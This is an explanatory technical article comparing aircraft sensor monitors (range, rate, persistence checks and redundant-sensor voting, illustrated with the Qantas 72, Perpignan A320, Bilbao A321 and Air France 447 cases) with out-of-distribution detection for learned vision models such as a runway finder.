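# Avionics input monitoring compared with out-of-distribution detection for learned models

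## Sensor monitors and detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Avionics are an aircraft's electronic systems, and most of them depend on measured values such as airspeed, altitude, acceleration, and the angle at which the air meets the wing. Any of these values can be wrong, so aircraft computers check them continuously using functions called monitors. A monitor checks a signal or another function and acts if the check fails. It may compare a value with fixed limits, compare duplicate sensors with each other, or wait to see whether a fault lasts.

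Machine-learning researchers have developed another kind of check, the out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which scores how unlike a model's training data an input is and rejects the input past a threshold. They built these detectors because trained models tend to do less well on inputs that don't resemble their training examples. Aviation engineers are interested because they now want to use trained models in aircraft, for instance to find a runway in a camera image, and these models need some protection against inputs they cannot handle. Like a sensor monitor, an OOD detector would sit between an input and the function that uses it. It is much less clear whether engineers could rely on it to the same extent, because a sensor monitor must meet demanding certification requirements before anyone may rely on it.

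### From probe to flight computer

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying as Qantas flight 72 twice pitched down in cruise. The A330 is a good example because the ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, described its sensor system in unusual detail after the incident.

An aircraft calculates its airspeed from air pressure. A pitot probe takes in the pressure of the oncoming air, and static ports on the fuselage take in the pressure of the surrounding air. Air data modules convert both pressures into digital signals and send them to a computer called the air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU), which works out airspeed and altitude.

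A vane on the forward fuselage measures angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, by lining up with the airflow. It sends its position directly to the ADIRU as an electrical signal on two independent outputs. The ADIRU uses the reading only if the outputs agree, corrects it for a 25° offset and for the position of the flaps and slats, and sends out the result 16 times a second. If the angle of attack is too steep, the wing stalls, rapidly losing lift.

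Instruments inside the ADIRU measure acceleration and rotation without a probe. The unit adds up the small changes from a known starting point to track the aircraft's attitude, speed and position, so an error in an inertial value carries over into the values computed after it. Nearly every air data sample is independent, so a bad one doesn't affect the next.

The A330 has three ADIRUs, each with its own vane and pitot probe. Each chain from probe to ADIRU is a sensor channel, and all three channels feed each of the three primary flight control computers. The channels are not quite fully separate, because the aircraft has only two air temperature probes and ADIRUs 1 and 3 share one.

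Monitoring happens at several points along this path. Each ADIRU tests itself and attaches a status code that marks its data as valid or invalid, and the receiving computers ignore invalid data. Self-tests can miss a fault, so some receiving computers also run their own checks. The flight control computers and the autopilot compare values from the three ADIRUs. If a value fails, the outcome depends on the design. The flight control computers reject a deviating angle of attack and use a stored value for 1.2 seconds. The autopilot disconnects and alerts the pilots. The captain's display keeps using ADIRU 1 until somebody turns a switch to make ADIRU 3 its source.

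### False alarms and missed detections

Suppose a monitor rejects any airspeed that changes by more than a set amount between one sample and the next. If the aircraft flies into a sharp gust, the airspeed really does jump, and the monitor rejects a correct reading, which is a false alarm. If ice slowly blocks the pitot probe, the reading can fall gradually enough to stay under the limit, and the monitor accepts a wrong reading, which is a missed detection. A tighter limit would catch the falling reading sooner but would also reject more correct readings during gusts.

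Designers often accept later warnings to avoid false ones. The A330's stall warning, for example, monitors the aircraft's condition rather than a sensor's health, but it also uses a threshold. In the standard flight-control mode, Airbus set that threshold at 23°, although the angle of attack in cruise is typically 2 to 3° and seldom leaves the range from 1 to 10°. According to the ATSB, the threshold was set that high to prevent unwarranted activations. A late warning is easier to tolerate in that mode because the flight control system pushes the nose down if the angle grows too large. When that protection is lost, the threshold varies with current flight conditions.

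On flight 72, a missed detection led to false alarms. At 0440:26, ADIRU 1 began to send spikes, or brief wrong values. Its self-tests detected the problem in the inertial data and flagged those values as invalid. The air data, including angle of attack and airspeed, was still marked valid because none of the self-tests checked for this type of fault. The warning system worked as designed on the false data, and the crew heard stall and overspeed warnings although the aircraft was near neither condition. Two minutes after the first spikes, the flight control computers, whose own comparison could not handle spikes 1.2 seconds apart, commanded the nose down. The flight's two pitch-downs injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, nine of them crew.

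### A function learned from images

In conventional avionics, an engineer specifies what the software must do, and reviewers can trace the code back to the specification. A learned function is an aircraft function whose behaviour comes from a model trained on data. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* that tracing and formal analysis do not directly apply to such a function, because nobody specified its behaviour.

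One example of a learned model is a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image during landing. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines a machine-learning model in its 2024 concept paper as "a parameterised function that maps inputs to outputs". Here the input is the image and the output is the runway's position in it. During training, a learning algorithm runs the network on thousands of images for which the correct answer is known, adjusting the parameters after each one to reduce the network's error. The developers can then freeze the parameters so that the network does not learn in flight.

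Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built a small runway finder of this sort by training a ready-made object detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, generated with Google Earth Studio. They tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways, and it went wrong on about 20% of them. However, some of those images lay outside the conditions for which they had designed the network, and the scoring was strict. A detection counted as correct only if the overlap between the predicted box and the true box was at least 70% of the total area the two boxes covered.

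The reason for the strictness is that a landing system would compute the aircraft's position from where the runway appears in the image. From several kilometres away, the runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and Valentin and colleagues say that an error of more than two pixels can shift the computed position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the approach path.

The usual kind of sensor monitor is hard to build around this network. Three angle-of-attack vanes can check one another because all three measure the same thing by simple, well-understood means. Dario and colleagues note that there is no straightforward alternative to a deep neural network for reading a picture, so there is no easy way to check the network's output against a second source.

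### Training distribution and operational design domain

The 6,410 images are a sample from the training distribution, which covers every image that the same process might have produced, with common kinds more probable than rare ones. An OOD input comes from a different distribution. EASA's definition adds that data collected at a different time, under different conditions or in a different environment are likely to be out of distribution.

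Read strictly, that makes nearly everything the runway finder would see in service out of distribution, because its training images are synthetic and an aircraft's camera takes photographs. Dario and colleagues kept real footage out of their tests to avoid having to adapt the network to it. In practice, then, inputs are out of distribution to varying degrees. Nobody can inspect the distribution itself, so a detector has to use a measurable proxy, such as the brightness of the training images.

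Researchers distinguish two ways an input can depart from the training data. In a covariate shift, the scene is of a familiar kind but looks different because of weather, lighting or a different camera. In a semantic shift, the content is new. For example, a parked aircraft on a runway would be a semantic shift for the runway finder if no training image had contained one.

The operational design domain (ODD) is a human-written specification of the operating conditions a learned component is designed for, including the range and distribution of each parameter. For the runway finder, Dario and colleagues wrote an ODD in which the aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8°, and no more than 4° to either side. Roll and yaw stay within 10°, and pitch is between level and 8° nose down. The runway must have distinctive markings and be fully visible,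 in clear daylight without fog or rain.

A network's operational design domain (ODD) can be narrower than the conditions in which the aircraft may fly, which EASA calls the operational domain. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes flights of a drone with a camera and a network that looked for people on a landing site. The drone's operational domain went up to 100 m and 15 m/s. The network's ODD covered only 20 to 50 m and speeds up to 10 m/s, partly because people shrink to a few pixels when the camera is too high and blur when it moves too fast.

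An ODD defines what the training data should cover, but the data may not match it. Dario and colleagues checked the 12,212 training images in their public data set against the landing ranges above and kept only the 7,868 (64%) that fell inside. The opposite gap, where an input meets every condition in the ODD but is of a kind missing from the training data, is harder to find. Dario and colleagues use the term OOD threat only for this case. The ODD may also be incomplete. EASA uses the word novelty for data that satisfy every listed parameter but would have fallen outside the ODD if the engineers had thought to list one more. For example, glare from a wet runway just after a shower might be a novelty for the runway finder, whose ODD lists rain but not reflections.

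These definitions come from Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper. EASA (2026) has since opened a proposed Issue 3 for comment until 12 August 2026, so the wording may change.

### A false signal and an unfamiliar scene

A sensor monitor tests whether a measured value agrees with the physical quantity it is supposed to represent, while an OOD detector tests whether the training data contained anything like the input. An input can pass either test and fail the other.

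If the runway finder's camera is working properly in fog, a sensor monitor should accept its image, which accurately shows what lies ahead. An OOD detector should reject the same image because the training images show clear days. The network may still perform acceptably. When Dario and colleagues added a medium level of artificial fog to their test images, the network's error rate rose from about 20% to 26%. The set of inputs that a model handles acceptably, called its model scope, is not the same as its training distribution.

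False alarms are harder to define for a learned model than for an airspeed sensor. An airspeed reading is good if it matches the actual airspeed to within a tolerance. For a network that finds runways in images, a "good" input could mean one that resembles the training data or one that the network gets right. If a detector rejects a foggy image in which the network would have found the runway, it is correct by the first standard but raises a false alarm by the second. Published results depend a great deal on which standard the researchers used.

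In the reverse case, a faulty sensor reports a familiar value. Such a fault contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 on 27 November 2008, which killed seven people. *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, by the French accident investigation office BEA, covers the flight, a check flight from Perpignan before the aircraft's return to its owner. In level flight at about 32,000 feet, two of the aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors stopped moving for the rest of the flight. Code7700, a website for pilots, reproduces the investigators' figures for the frozen vanes, 4.2 and 3.8°, which are consistent with normal cruise. The crew did not notice the fault. They later slowed the aircraft to test its stall protection, lost control, and crashed into the sea.

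A detector that scored those readings one at a time would not have flagged them, because thousands of hours of good data contain the same numbers. The readings were wrong because they no longer reflected the air outside. A detector that also used airspeed and pitch might have flagged an odd combination once the aircraft slowed down, but by then the margin was shrinking. It would have found nothing unusual in the hour or so of ordinary flight before that.

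Sometimes the same image has both kinds of problem. Dario and colleagues also degraded their test images with blur and noise to imitate hardware defects such as a badly calibrated camera. An OOD detector may reject both a defocused image and a foggy one, with a score that doesn't distinguish the two causes. The remedies differ, because a second camera solves the problem of a broken lens but doesn't help in fog, where its images would be foggy too.

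A learned function with its own check still needs the older monitors. The ODD check that Dario and colleagues designed for the runway finder assumes that satellite navigation and inertial sensors supply the aircraft's position and attitude. If those values are wrong and no monitor detects the error, the check will pass an image taken far outside the ODD.

An OOD detector that guards a learned function in a certified aircraft has to meet the same requirements as a sensor monitor. Engineers must know how often it will fail to work, so that they can compare that figure with the probability limits for failures of each severity. There must be evidence of its coverage, the share of dangerous inputs that it catches. ADIRU 1 had tests for almost every fault its makers had foreseen, but they had not foreseen the one that occurred. Designers must also know the detector's false alarm rate, which is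 how often it rejects good inputs, and be able to lower it without letting more bad inputs through.

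## Range, rate and persistence checks on a single signal

The simplest sensor monitors use only one signal. They compare each new sample with fixed limits or with earlier samples, which takes very little computation on a flight computer. In the definitions below, x(i) is the latest sample, x(i−1) is the one before it, and Δt is the time between them.

### Range, rate and stuck-value checks

A range check accepts a sample if L ≤ x(i) ≤ U, where L and U are the lowest and highest values the quantity can physically take. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report on Qantas flight 72, describes range checks on many outputs of the ADIRU that failed. The unit capped groundspeed at 1,000 knots and set airspeed to zero once the computed value fell below 30 knots. Range checks catch dead sensors and wild values but miss wrong values inside the limits. The limits have to be wide because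 a check that held angle of attack to the A330's usual cruise range of 1 to 10° would reject correct values just as the aircraft approached a stall.

A rate check accepts a sample if |x(i) − x(i−1)| ≤ RΔt, where R is the fastest change that the aircraft and the air around it can produce. On flight 72, the angle of attack from ADIRU 1 went from 2.1° to 50.6° and back. At 16 values a second, a jump of that size between consecutive values is a rate of about 780° per second, far beyond anything an airliner can do.

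Choosing the rate limit R takes care because subtracting successive samples amplifies noise. If each sample carries random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1° and samples arrive 20 times a second, the noise in the apparent rate has a standard deviation of about 2.8° per second. Faster sampling makes this worse. A rate check also catches a jump only when it happens. If the signal then stays at the wrong value, the next difference is zero and the sample passes. Designers can compare each sample with the last accepted value instead, but then they have to widen the allowance over time, and eventually any value passes.

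A stuck-value check takes the last W samples and rejects the signal if the largest and smallest differ by less than a small amount ε. It relies on a healthy signal never being still. Goupil, Dayre and Brot, three Airbus engineers, point out in *From theory to flight tests* (2014) that a long-range aircraft can cruise for hours with no noticeable variation in its flight parameters. The check might have caught the two vanes that froze before the Perpignan crash, but only with ε set below the normal jitter of a healthy vane in level flight. A jammed vane's signal can also vary because of electrical noise picked up on the way to the computer.

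Airbus's specification for the ADIRU listed ten ways an output could fail and required the manufacturer to estimate how often each would happen for 53 parameters. The table applies the three checks to the ATSB's version of that list.

| Output failure | Result of the three checks |
|---|---|
| Loss of transmission | No sample arrives to check, so the computer needs a timer |
| Frozen output | The stuck-value check catches it if the true value ought to be moving |
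| Large error (outside the defined range) | The range check catches it |
| Limited error (inside the range) | The rate check catches a sudden start; otherwise it passes |
| Large drift, limited drift | Usually passes until the value reaches a range limit |
| Oscillation around a central value | The rate check catches large, fast swings |
| Gain error (a multiple of the true value) | Passes unless the result leaves the range |
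| Transport delay (late data) | Passes, because the values were once correct |
| Indeterminate output (any value at all) | Depends on the values |

Slow drift is the hardest of these to catch. A reading that drifts by 1° a minute changes by less than a thousandth of a degree between samples at 20 samples a second, so it passes the rate check, and it stays in range for a long time. To catch it, a monitor needs a second quantity to compare it with. The ADIRU had one such test, which compared angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch attitude above Mach 0.75 in straight and level flight, when the two should be nearly equal. A difference of 0.6° or more produced a message for maintenance staff but no alert for the pilots. On flight 72 the test probably never ran, because it used inertial data that the unit had already flagged as invalid.

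### Waiting for a fault to last

A monitor that acted on every failed check would reject many healthy sensors. Designers therefore add a persistence filter, which confirms a fault only after repeated failures, such as k in a row or m among the last n samples.

Suppose the error in a healthy signal is Gaussian, and a sample fails the check if its error exceeds three standard deviations in either direction. Each sample then has a 0.0027 probability of failing. At 20 samples a second, or 72,000 an hour, a healthy sensor fails the check about 194 times an hour. Now suppose the monitor declares a fault only after five failures in a row. If the samples are independent, the probability that a given five in a row all fail is 0.0027⁵, or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. Multiplying by 72,000 gives about 10⁻⁸ false alarms per hour, or one in 100 million hours. Waiting for five failures delays confirmation of a real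 fault by about a quarter of a second.

Each extra sample adds 50 milliseconds of delay and divides the false alarm rate by about 370. Two failures in a row would still occur about every two hours, and three in a row about every 700 hours. To match the five-sample rate with single samples, designers would have to raise the threshold from 3σ to about 7.4σ, which would let through errors more than twice as large.

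This calculation is valid only if the samples are independent, because it multiplies their probabilities. If instead half of all failed samples were followed immediately by another failure, the 194 failures an hour would fall into about 97 runs, and one run in 16 would reach five samples. That would produce about six false alarms an hour instead of one in 100 million hours, with the same sensor, threshold and number of failed samples.

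Successive samples of a real signal are often correlated, because a gust that lasts half a second affects every sample taken during it. Sampling faster doesn't help, because it only measures the same gust more often. On the A330, some successive checks used the same value, because the flight control computers checked angle of attack 25 times a second while each ADIRU sent only 16 new values a second. Successive camera images are also much alike, so the same difficulty arises when an OOD detector scores them.

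Engineers therefore can't get a confirmation time from the noise formula alone. They also need to know how long real disturbances last and set the confirmation time longer than that.

Persistence checks also miss some intermittent faults, because a single good sample resets the count of consecutive failures. The ADIRU on flight 72 tested its eight air data lines in turn, each about once a second, by sending out a dummy value and reading it back. Three failures in a row on one line produced a maintenance message. The unit marked its air data invalid and warned the pilots only if all eight lines failed three times in a row. The ATSB thinks the test likely found a problem on some of the lines that cleared before the condition for a warning was met.

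An m-of-n rule tolerates gaps between failures better than a rule that requires consecutive failures, but it gives more false alarms. With the independent noise above, requiring four failures in any five samples gives about one false alarm in 65,000 hours.

### Two spikes 1.2 seconds apart

The A330's flight control computers combined a persistence filter with a stored value. They checked the three angle-of-attack values every 40 milliseconds, using these rules:

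1. If any value differed from the middle one of the three by more than a threshold for more than a second, the computer rejected that ADIRU's air data for the rest of the flight.
2. To control the aircraft, the computer normally averaged values 1 and 2 and limited how fast the average could change.
3. If value 1 or value 2 differed from the middle one by more than the threshold, even briefly, the computer ignored the new readings and used the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
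4. When the 1.2 seconds ended, the computer averaged the current values 1 and 2 and used the result for one sample, with no rate limit and no comparison with the middle value. It then went back to rule 2.

These rules work for a value that jumps and stays wrong, because the computer rejects it after one second, before the stored value expires, and uses value 3 instead. They also work for a single short spike, which ends before the computer takes a new reading.

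These checks fail if a second spike is present when the computer stops holding an earlier value. On Qantas Flight 72, a first spike in the angle of attack from ADIRU 1 made the flight control computer hold a value of 2.3° for 1.2 seconds. The spike lasted less than a second, so the computer did not reject the unit. When the 1.2 seconds ended, ADIRU 1 was again sending 50.6° while ADIRU 2 was correctly sending 2.3°. The computer averaged the two and used about 26°.

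The rate limit applied again from the next sample, so when the spike ended, the computer's value could only fall slowly back to the true one. Airbus reproduced the recorded elevator movements in simulation by assuming that the second spike lasted about 400 milliseconds after the stored value expired. Two protections against a high angle of attack responded together, one with 4° of nose-down elevator and the other with 6°. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' sidesticks had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

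The computers had a range check that would have reduced the effect if it had triggered. If the computed angle went outside −10 to +30°, they changed to a control mode without the protection that contributed the 4°. But they applied this check after averaging, which had already reduced 50.6° to 26°. The ADIRU's own range checks didn't help either. The ATSB concluded that the unit's processor had probably paired the data for one parameter with the label for another after those checks had run. Most of the spikes, including those in angle of attack, were within the allowed range anyway.

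ADIRU 1 sent dozens of spikes before landing, and the rules kept almost all of them from affecting the flight controls. A similar failure on a 2006 flight produced false stall warnings for half an hour but had no reported effect on the flight path.

Airbus introduced the flaw while fixing a false alarm. In December 1991, during a test flight of the related A340, two angle-of-attack values from the same side of the aircraft were briefly wrong together, and the computers rejected the correct one from the other side. Airbus redesigned the algorithm and added the stored value. It set the limit at 1.2 seconds, which it considered the longest time the aircraft could safely manoeuvre on an old value. For the same reason, the computer had to take a fresh reading before it could store a value again.

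The engineers knew that angle-of-attack spikes happened on many flights, but they had seen very few on any one flight. The ADIRU manufacturer had not foreseen repeated spikes either, and the specification did not state whether the ten output failures were permanent or intermittent. Testing was unlikely to find the problem, because nobody would have tested two spikes with that spacing unless they already suspected it.

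### How Airbus changed the algorithm

Airbus first responded, eight days after the accident, by instructing crews to switch off the air data and inertial parts of an ADIRU if they saw the kind of inertial fault message that had appeared on flight 72. The same failure occurred on another Qantas A330 on 27 December 2008. The crew followed the procedure, which stopped the air data but not the inertial data, so Airbus revised it.

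The new software still averages values 1 and 2, but it no longer stores an old value for 1.2 seconds. The ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011) describes extra comparisons between the three values and a new check on each value for inconsistency or oscillation over time. If a value fails that check, the computer rejects the ADIRU's air data for the rest of the flight, and the warning system stops issuing stall warnings based on it. A series of spikes that each last less than a second, which the one-second rule missed, can now lead to a rejection.

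Qantas had installed the interim version on all its A330s by November 2009. By the end of 2011, EASA had certified the later versions for all but one of the A330 and A340 models. The ADIRU manufacturer also modified its unit to better detect data transmission failures.

The ATSB mentions other changes that would have worked: a rate limit and a range check on each of the three inputs, and a comparison between angle of attack and pitch. All are simple, but each would have added processing and its own chance of error, and in 1991 nobody had identified a need for them.

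### Setting thresholds and confirmation times

Airbus has targets for both false alarms and missed detections. Goupil and colleagues explain that a monitor's false alarms must be rarer than failures of the flight control computer it runs on, since otherwise the monitor would make the aircraft less reliable. The probability that a fault occurs and the monitor misses it must be below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. A monitor for a rare fault can therefore miss a larger share of cases than a monitor for a common one and still meet the target.

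The consequences of a fault limit how large it may grow and how long it may last. A spurious signal that makes a control surface oscillate, for example, puts extra load on the structure. If the monitor catches the oscillation early, engineers can make the structure lighter. *Airbus Efforts Towards Advanced Fault Diagnosis for Flight Control System Actuators* describes how tighter structural objectives require monitors to detect smaller faults in less time. Engineers therefore can't reduce false alarms simply by raising the threshold or waiting longer.

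The remaining option is to reduce the noise. If σ halves, a 3σ threshold halves with it and the false alarm rate stays the same. Airbus and the University of Bordeaux took a similar approach to detecting jammed control surfaces. The existing monitor subtracts one redundant signal from another and compares the difference with a threshold. The engineers added a Kalman filter between these two steps. A Kalman filter estimates a quantity by combining a model's prediction with each new measurement, which removes much of the noise. They kept the existing decision logic, which was already proven in service, and halved the threshold.

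They then ran the new version on 15 flights of an Airbus A380, 70 hours in all, to see how it behaved on a healthy aircraft. Seventy hours can reveal a badly set threshold but can't confirm a very low false alarm rate. Even if there were no false alarms, the flights would show with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about one in 23 hours. Airbus also relies on recorded flight data, ground rigs and many simulated flights under varied conditions. For safety, it injects faults only in simulators and offline tests.

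Goupil and colleagues add practical requirements. A monitor should have few settings, and engineers who are not specialists in the method should be able to adjust them for another sensor or aircraft. It must settle quickly, because pilots may reset a flight control computer in the air. Its false alarm rate must stay acceptable when other equipment has already failed.

The right confirmation time can change during a flight. On the A330, the main protection against a high angle of attack acts immediately when the aircraft is more than 500 feet above the ground. Below that height, the angle must stay too high for two seconds before it acts, which makes a false nose-down command less likely where there is little room to recover. Because the computers reject an angle-of-attack value that stays wrong for more than one second, spikes from a single ADIRU cannot trigger this protection near the ground.

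ARP6539, a recommended practice from the standards organization SAE International, covers the steps for validating and verifying monitors in complex flight control systems. Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues, in *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, describe the core of the practice as a monitor performance analysis. The analysis identifies the parameters that a monitor's specification should include, such as its resistance to nuisance trips (false alarms) and the times it needs to confirm a fault and react.

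The time to confirm a fault and the time to switch to another source must together fit within the time that the aircraft can tolerate the fault. If an aircraft can tolerate a wrong value for one second and switching takes 0.3 seconds, the monitor has 0.7 seconds to confirm the fault, or 14 samples at 20 samples a second. If ordinary gusts can last longer than that, no persistence setting can both ignore gusts and confirm faults in time, and the engineers need a cleaner signal or a second source to compare it with.

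## Voting and comparison between redundant sensors

A slowly drifting reading can pass range and rate checks for a long time, but it moves away from the readings of healthy sensors that measure the same quantity. Comparing redundant sensors therefore catches the fault however slowly it develops. The method does not work when the sensors fail together in the same way, which has happened on several flights.

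### Comparing two channels

A duplex comparison accepts two channels if their readings differ by no more than a fixed tolerance T, so that |x₁ − x₂| ≤ T. Healthy channels never agree exactly, because probes at different places on the fuselage meet slightly different airflow and each channel adds its own noise. If the noise in each channel is independent and has a standard deviation of 0.1°, the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.14°. The tolerance has to cover that noise and any steady offset between the two probes.

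A difference larger than T means that at least one channel is wrong, but not which one. If the two airspeeds are 270 and 240 knots, either could be right, and an average of 255 is wrong in both cases. Unless another check identifies the bad channel, the safe response is to stop using either. An autopilot that loses its airspeed this way disconnects, and the pilots fly by hand. This is acceptable for a function the pilots can do without for the rest of the flight, but not for one that has to keep working.

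### Median selection with three channels

A third channel usually shows which of the other two is wrong when they disagree. In a triplex system with median selection, the computer uses the middle of the three values. It measures how far each channel is from that median and excludes a channel that stays too far away for too long.

In the example below, ice slowly blocks the pitot probe of channel 1, and the airspeed reading from channel 1 falls by 2 knots a second. The other two channels stay at 270 and 268 knots. Once a second, the monitor checks whether any channel is more than 10 knots from the median, and it excludes a channel that fails three checks in a row. The numbers are illustrative.

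| Time (s) | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Value used | Channel 1's distance from median | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 272 | 270 | 268 | 270 | 2 | Accepts all three |
| 2 | 268 | 270 | 268 | 268 | 0 | Accepts all three |
| 4 | 264 | 270 | 268 | 268 | 4 | Accepts all three |
| 6 | 260 | 270 | 268 | 268 | 8 | Accepts all three |
| 8 | 256 | 270 | 268 | 268 | 12 | First failed check |
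| 10 | 252 | 270 | 268 | 268 | 16 | Third failed check, excludes channel 1 |
| 11 | 250 | 270 | 268 | 269 | – | Averages channels 2 and 3 |

The value used stays between 268 and 270 knots, although channel 1 is 16 knots below the median when the monitor excludes it. A plain average of all three channels would have fallen to 263 knots. Because the median masks a single fault from the first sample, designers can use a wide tolerance and a slow confirmation, which both reduce false alarms. After the exclusion, only two channels remain, and if they disagree, comparing them will not show which one is at fault.

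Averaging reduces noise more than taking the median. With independent Gaussian noise, the mean of three channels has 58% of the noise of one channel, while the median has 67%. Some triplex schemes compromise by giving the median a weight of one half and the other two values a quarter each. In the example, this weighting would give 264.5 knots at ten seconds.

Now suppose that ice blocks the probes of channels 1 and 2 together, so that both readings fall by 2 knots a second while channel 3 correctly stays at 268 knots. After two seconds, the median is channel 1's falling value. With the same tolerance and timing as before, channel 3 fails its first check at eight seconds, and the monitor excludes it at ten, although it is the only correct channel. The computer then averages the other two values, 252 and 250 knots.

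### Where an airliner makes the comparison

On the A330, several computers vote separately on the same data. For airspeed, the flight control computers use the median of three values. If one value deviates too far from the other two, they reject it and average the remaining pair. If those two then disagree, they reject both and change to alternate law, a control mode without protection against a high angle of attack. The angle-of-attack algorithm that failed on Qantas flight 72 averaged two channels instead of using the median.

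The A330's autopilot computers compare the ADIRU data themselves, and they disconnect the autopilot unless at least two ADIRUs supply valid air data and inertial data. The pilots can re-engage it once two sources agree again for about a second.

The newer A350 compares more sources, as BEA's *Incident to the AIRBUS A350-900 registered F-HTYO operated by Air France* (2025) describes. Each of three identical ADIRUs has a multi-function probe for speed, angle of attack and total air temperature, along with two static pressure probes and a separate probe for outside temperature. The standby instruments have their own pitot and static probes. The fifth source is a backup speed that the flight control computers calculate without any pitot probe.

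The flight control computers compare each of the five sources with a reference value, which they calculate from the sources they currently accept. With at least three valid sources, the aircraft stays in normal law, the standard mode with all protections. With two, it changes to alternate law. If only the backup remains, it changes to direct law, and the crew loses the autopilot and the protections.

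Unlike the A330's, the A350's flight controls can also accept a rejected source again once it agrees with the others. This suits temporary faults, such as icing, but a source with a varying error can be repeatedly rejected and accepted again.

### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

If each of three channels fails independently with probability p = 10⁻⁴ in an hour, the probability that two fail in the same hour is about 3p², because three different pairs can fail. This is 3 × 10⁻⁸, or about one hour in 33 million.

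Suppose that 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables all three channels at once, such as a maintenance error repeated on every probe. This is called a common-cause failure. Its probability is 0.01 × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is about 33 times the probability of two independent failures.

More redundancy doesn't help much. With five channels, the median is wrong only if three fail. The probability of three independent failures is about 10p³, or 10⁻¹¹, but the probability of a common-cause failure is still 10⁻⁶. If better sensors reduce p by a factor of ten, independent double failures become 100 times rarer, but common-cause failures become only ten times rarer.

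The 1% is an assumption that would be hard to replace with a measured figure. Common-cause failures outweigh independent ones once their share exceeds 3p, which here is 0.03%, or three failures in 10,000. A channel that fails once in 10,000 hours needs 100 million operating hours to produce 10,000 failures. Engineers therefore have to argue from the design that the channels are independent, by looking for anything they share.

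These figures also depend on how long a fault stays hidden and whether the failed channels agree. If a failed channel goes unnoticed throughout a ten-hour flight, the probability of two independent failures rises to 3 × 10⁻⁶ per flight, which is ten times the earlier hourly rate. Two vanes that jam independently, at random angles across a 40° range, will be within 1° of each other only about 5% of the time, so a vote would usually expose them. Vanes that freeze within a minute of each other in steady flight stop at nearly the same angle. If only cases in which two wrong values agree are counted, the earlier hourly rate for independent failures falls to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, while the common-cause rate may hardly change.

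### Two frozen vanes that agreed

Washing the aircraft was the shared cause of the sensor failures in the 2008 A320 accident near Perpignan. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the investigators' findings, workers rinsed the aircraft with high-pressure water three days before the flight, probably without properly taping over the gaps around its angle-of-attack sensors. Water entered at least two of the three sensors and froze on their internal bearings at altitude. The aircraft heats the vanes but not the inside of the sensor bodies.

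The crew's checks included the protection against a high angle of attack. They began this check at about 4,000 feet, although the manual required at least 10,000. The captain pulled the sidestick fully back and expected the protection to activate, but the two frozen vanes prevented it. The third sensor set off the stall warning when the aircraft had slowed to 99 knots with its nose 18.6° up, 62 seconds before the recording ended.

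A later incident suggests why one working sensor was not enough. On 5 November 2014, two of the three vanes on an Airbus A321 froze at about 4.5° as it climbed out of Bilbao. The *Interim Report* (2015) from Germany's accident investigation office, the BFU, includes Airbus's explanation of how the flight control computers use the vanes. They compare each value with the mean of all three and reject one that deviates too far. If values 1 and 2 both pass that test, the computers use only those two. If the Perpignan aircraft had the same rule, its third vane could not have triggered the protection, whether or not the computers had rejected its value.

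Over Spain, the frozen vanes instead triggered the protection when it was not needed. The protection acts at a lower angle as the aircraft goes faster, and at Mach 0.675 that angle was 4.2°, below the frozen reading. When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the flight controls pushed the nose down, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. The commander stopped the descent at about 27,000 feet by pulling the sidestick fully back.

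About a minute after the autopilot disengaged, the computers rejected the third channel, which was the correct one. Comparing each reading with the mean makes this unavoidable when the other two vanes agree on a wrong value. If the two faulty vanes read 4.5° and the good one reads 1.5°, the mean is 3.5°, so the good value is 2° from the mean and each bad one is only 1° from it.

The vote also misled technicians on the ground. A fault message named sensor 3, and they suggested switching off that channel if necessary. The crew did so, but nothing changed. About 20 minutes later, the technicians compared the three angles and realised that sensors 1 and 2 might have frozen. When the crew switched off channel 2, the aircraft changed to alternate law, which removed the protection, and they no longer had to hold the stick back.

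Airbus then told crews to switch off two of the three air data channels in such a case, and EASA made the procedure mandatory. The procedure relies on pilots to notice the one situation in which the vote gives the wrong result. EASA's *AD 2015-0087* (2015), since superseded, covered replacement of the sensors across the A320 family.

### Three iced pitot probes

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. At high altitude, a cloud can contain more ice crystals than a heated pitot probe can melt and drain. The crystals collect inside the tube, and the measured pressure falls towards that of the surrounding air, so the calculated airspeed drops. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two. The A330's three probes feed separate computers, but all three were in the same cloud, so they could ice up together.

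One recorded airspeed fell from 274 to 52 knots in about two seconds. The standby speed fell to 139 knots, recovered to 270 and then fell again. According to *A332, en-route, Atlantic Ocean, 2009*, the captain's display was wrong for 29 seconds, the standby display for 54 and the co-pilot's for up to 61.

Here the comparison did detect the fault, because the probes iced over at different moments and gave different wrong values. The A330 also checks for a fault that moves the median itself, and changes to alternate law if the voted airspeed falls by more than 30 knots in a second. According to BEA's *Final Report* (2012), the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed to alternate law. The pilots' control inputs then destabilised the flight path, and they did not connect the loss of airspeed with the procedure for it.

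A shared cause can therefore defeat redundancy in two ways. If the wrong values differ, the aircraft loses the function and the pilots must manage without it. If the values agree, the aircraft acts on them. Lopes, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Fault Diagnosis Techniques Applied to Aircraft Air Data Sensors*, list other shared causes, including covers left on pitot tubes, lightning strikes and damage to the nose. They warn that the same cause does not always produce the same pattern of errors, and that some causes may still be unknown.

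### Synthetic airspeed and analytical redundancy

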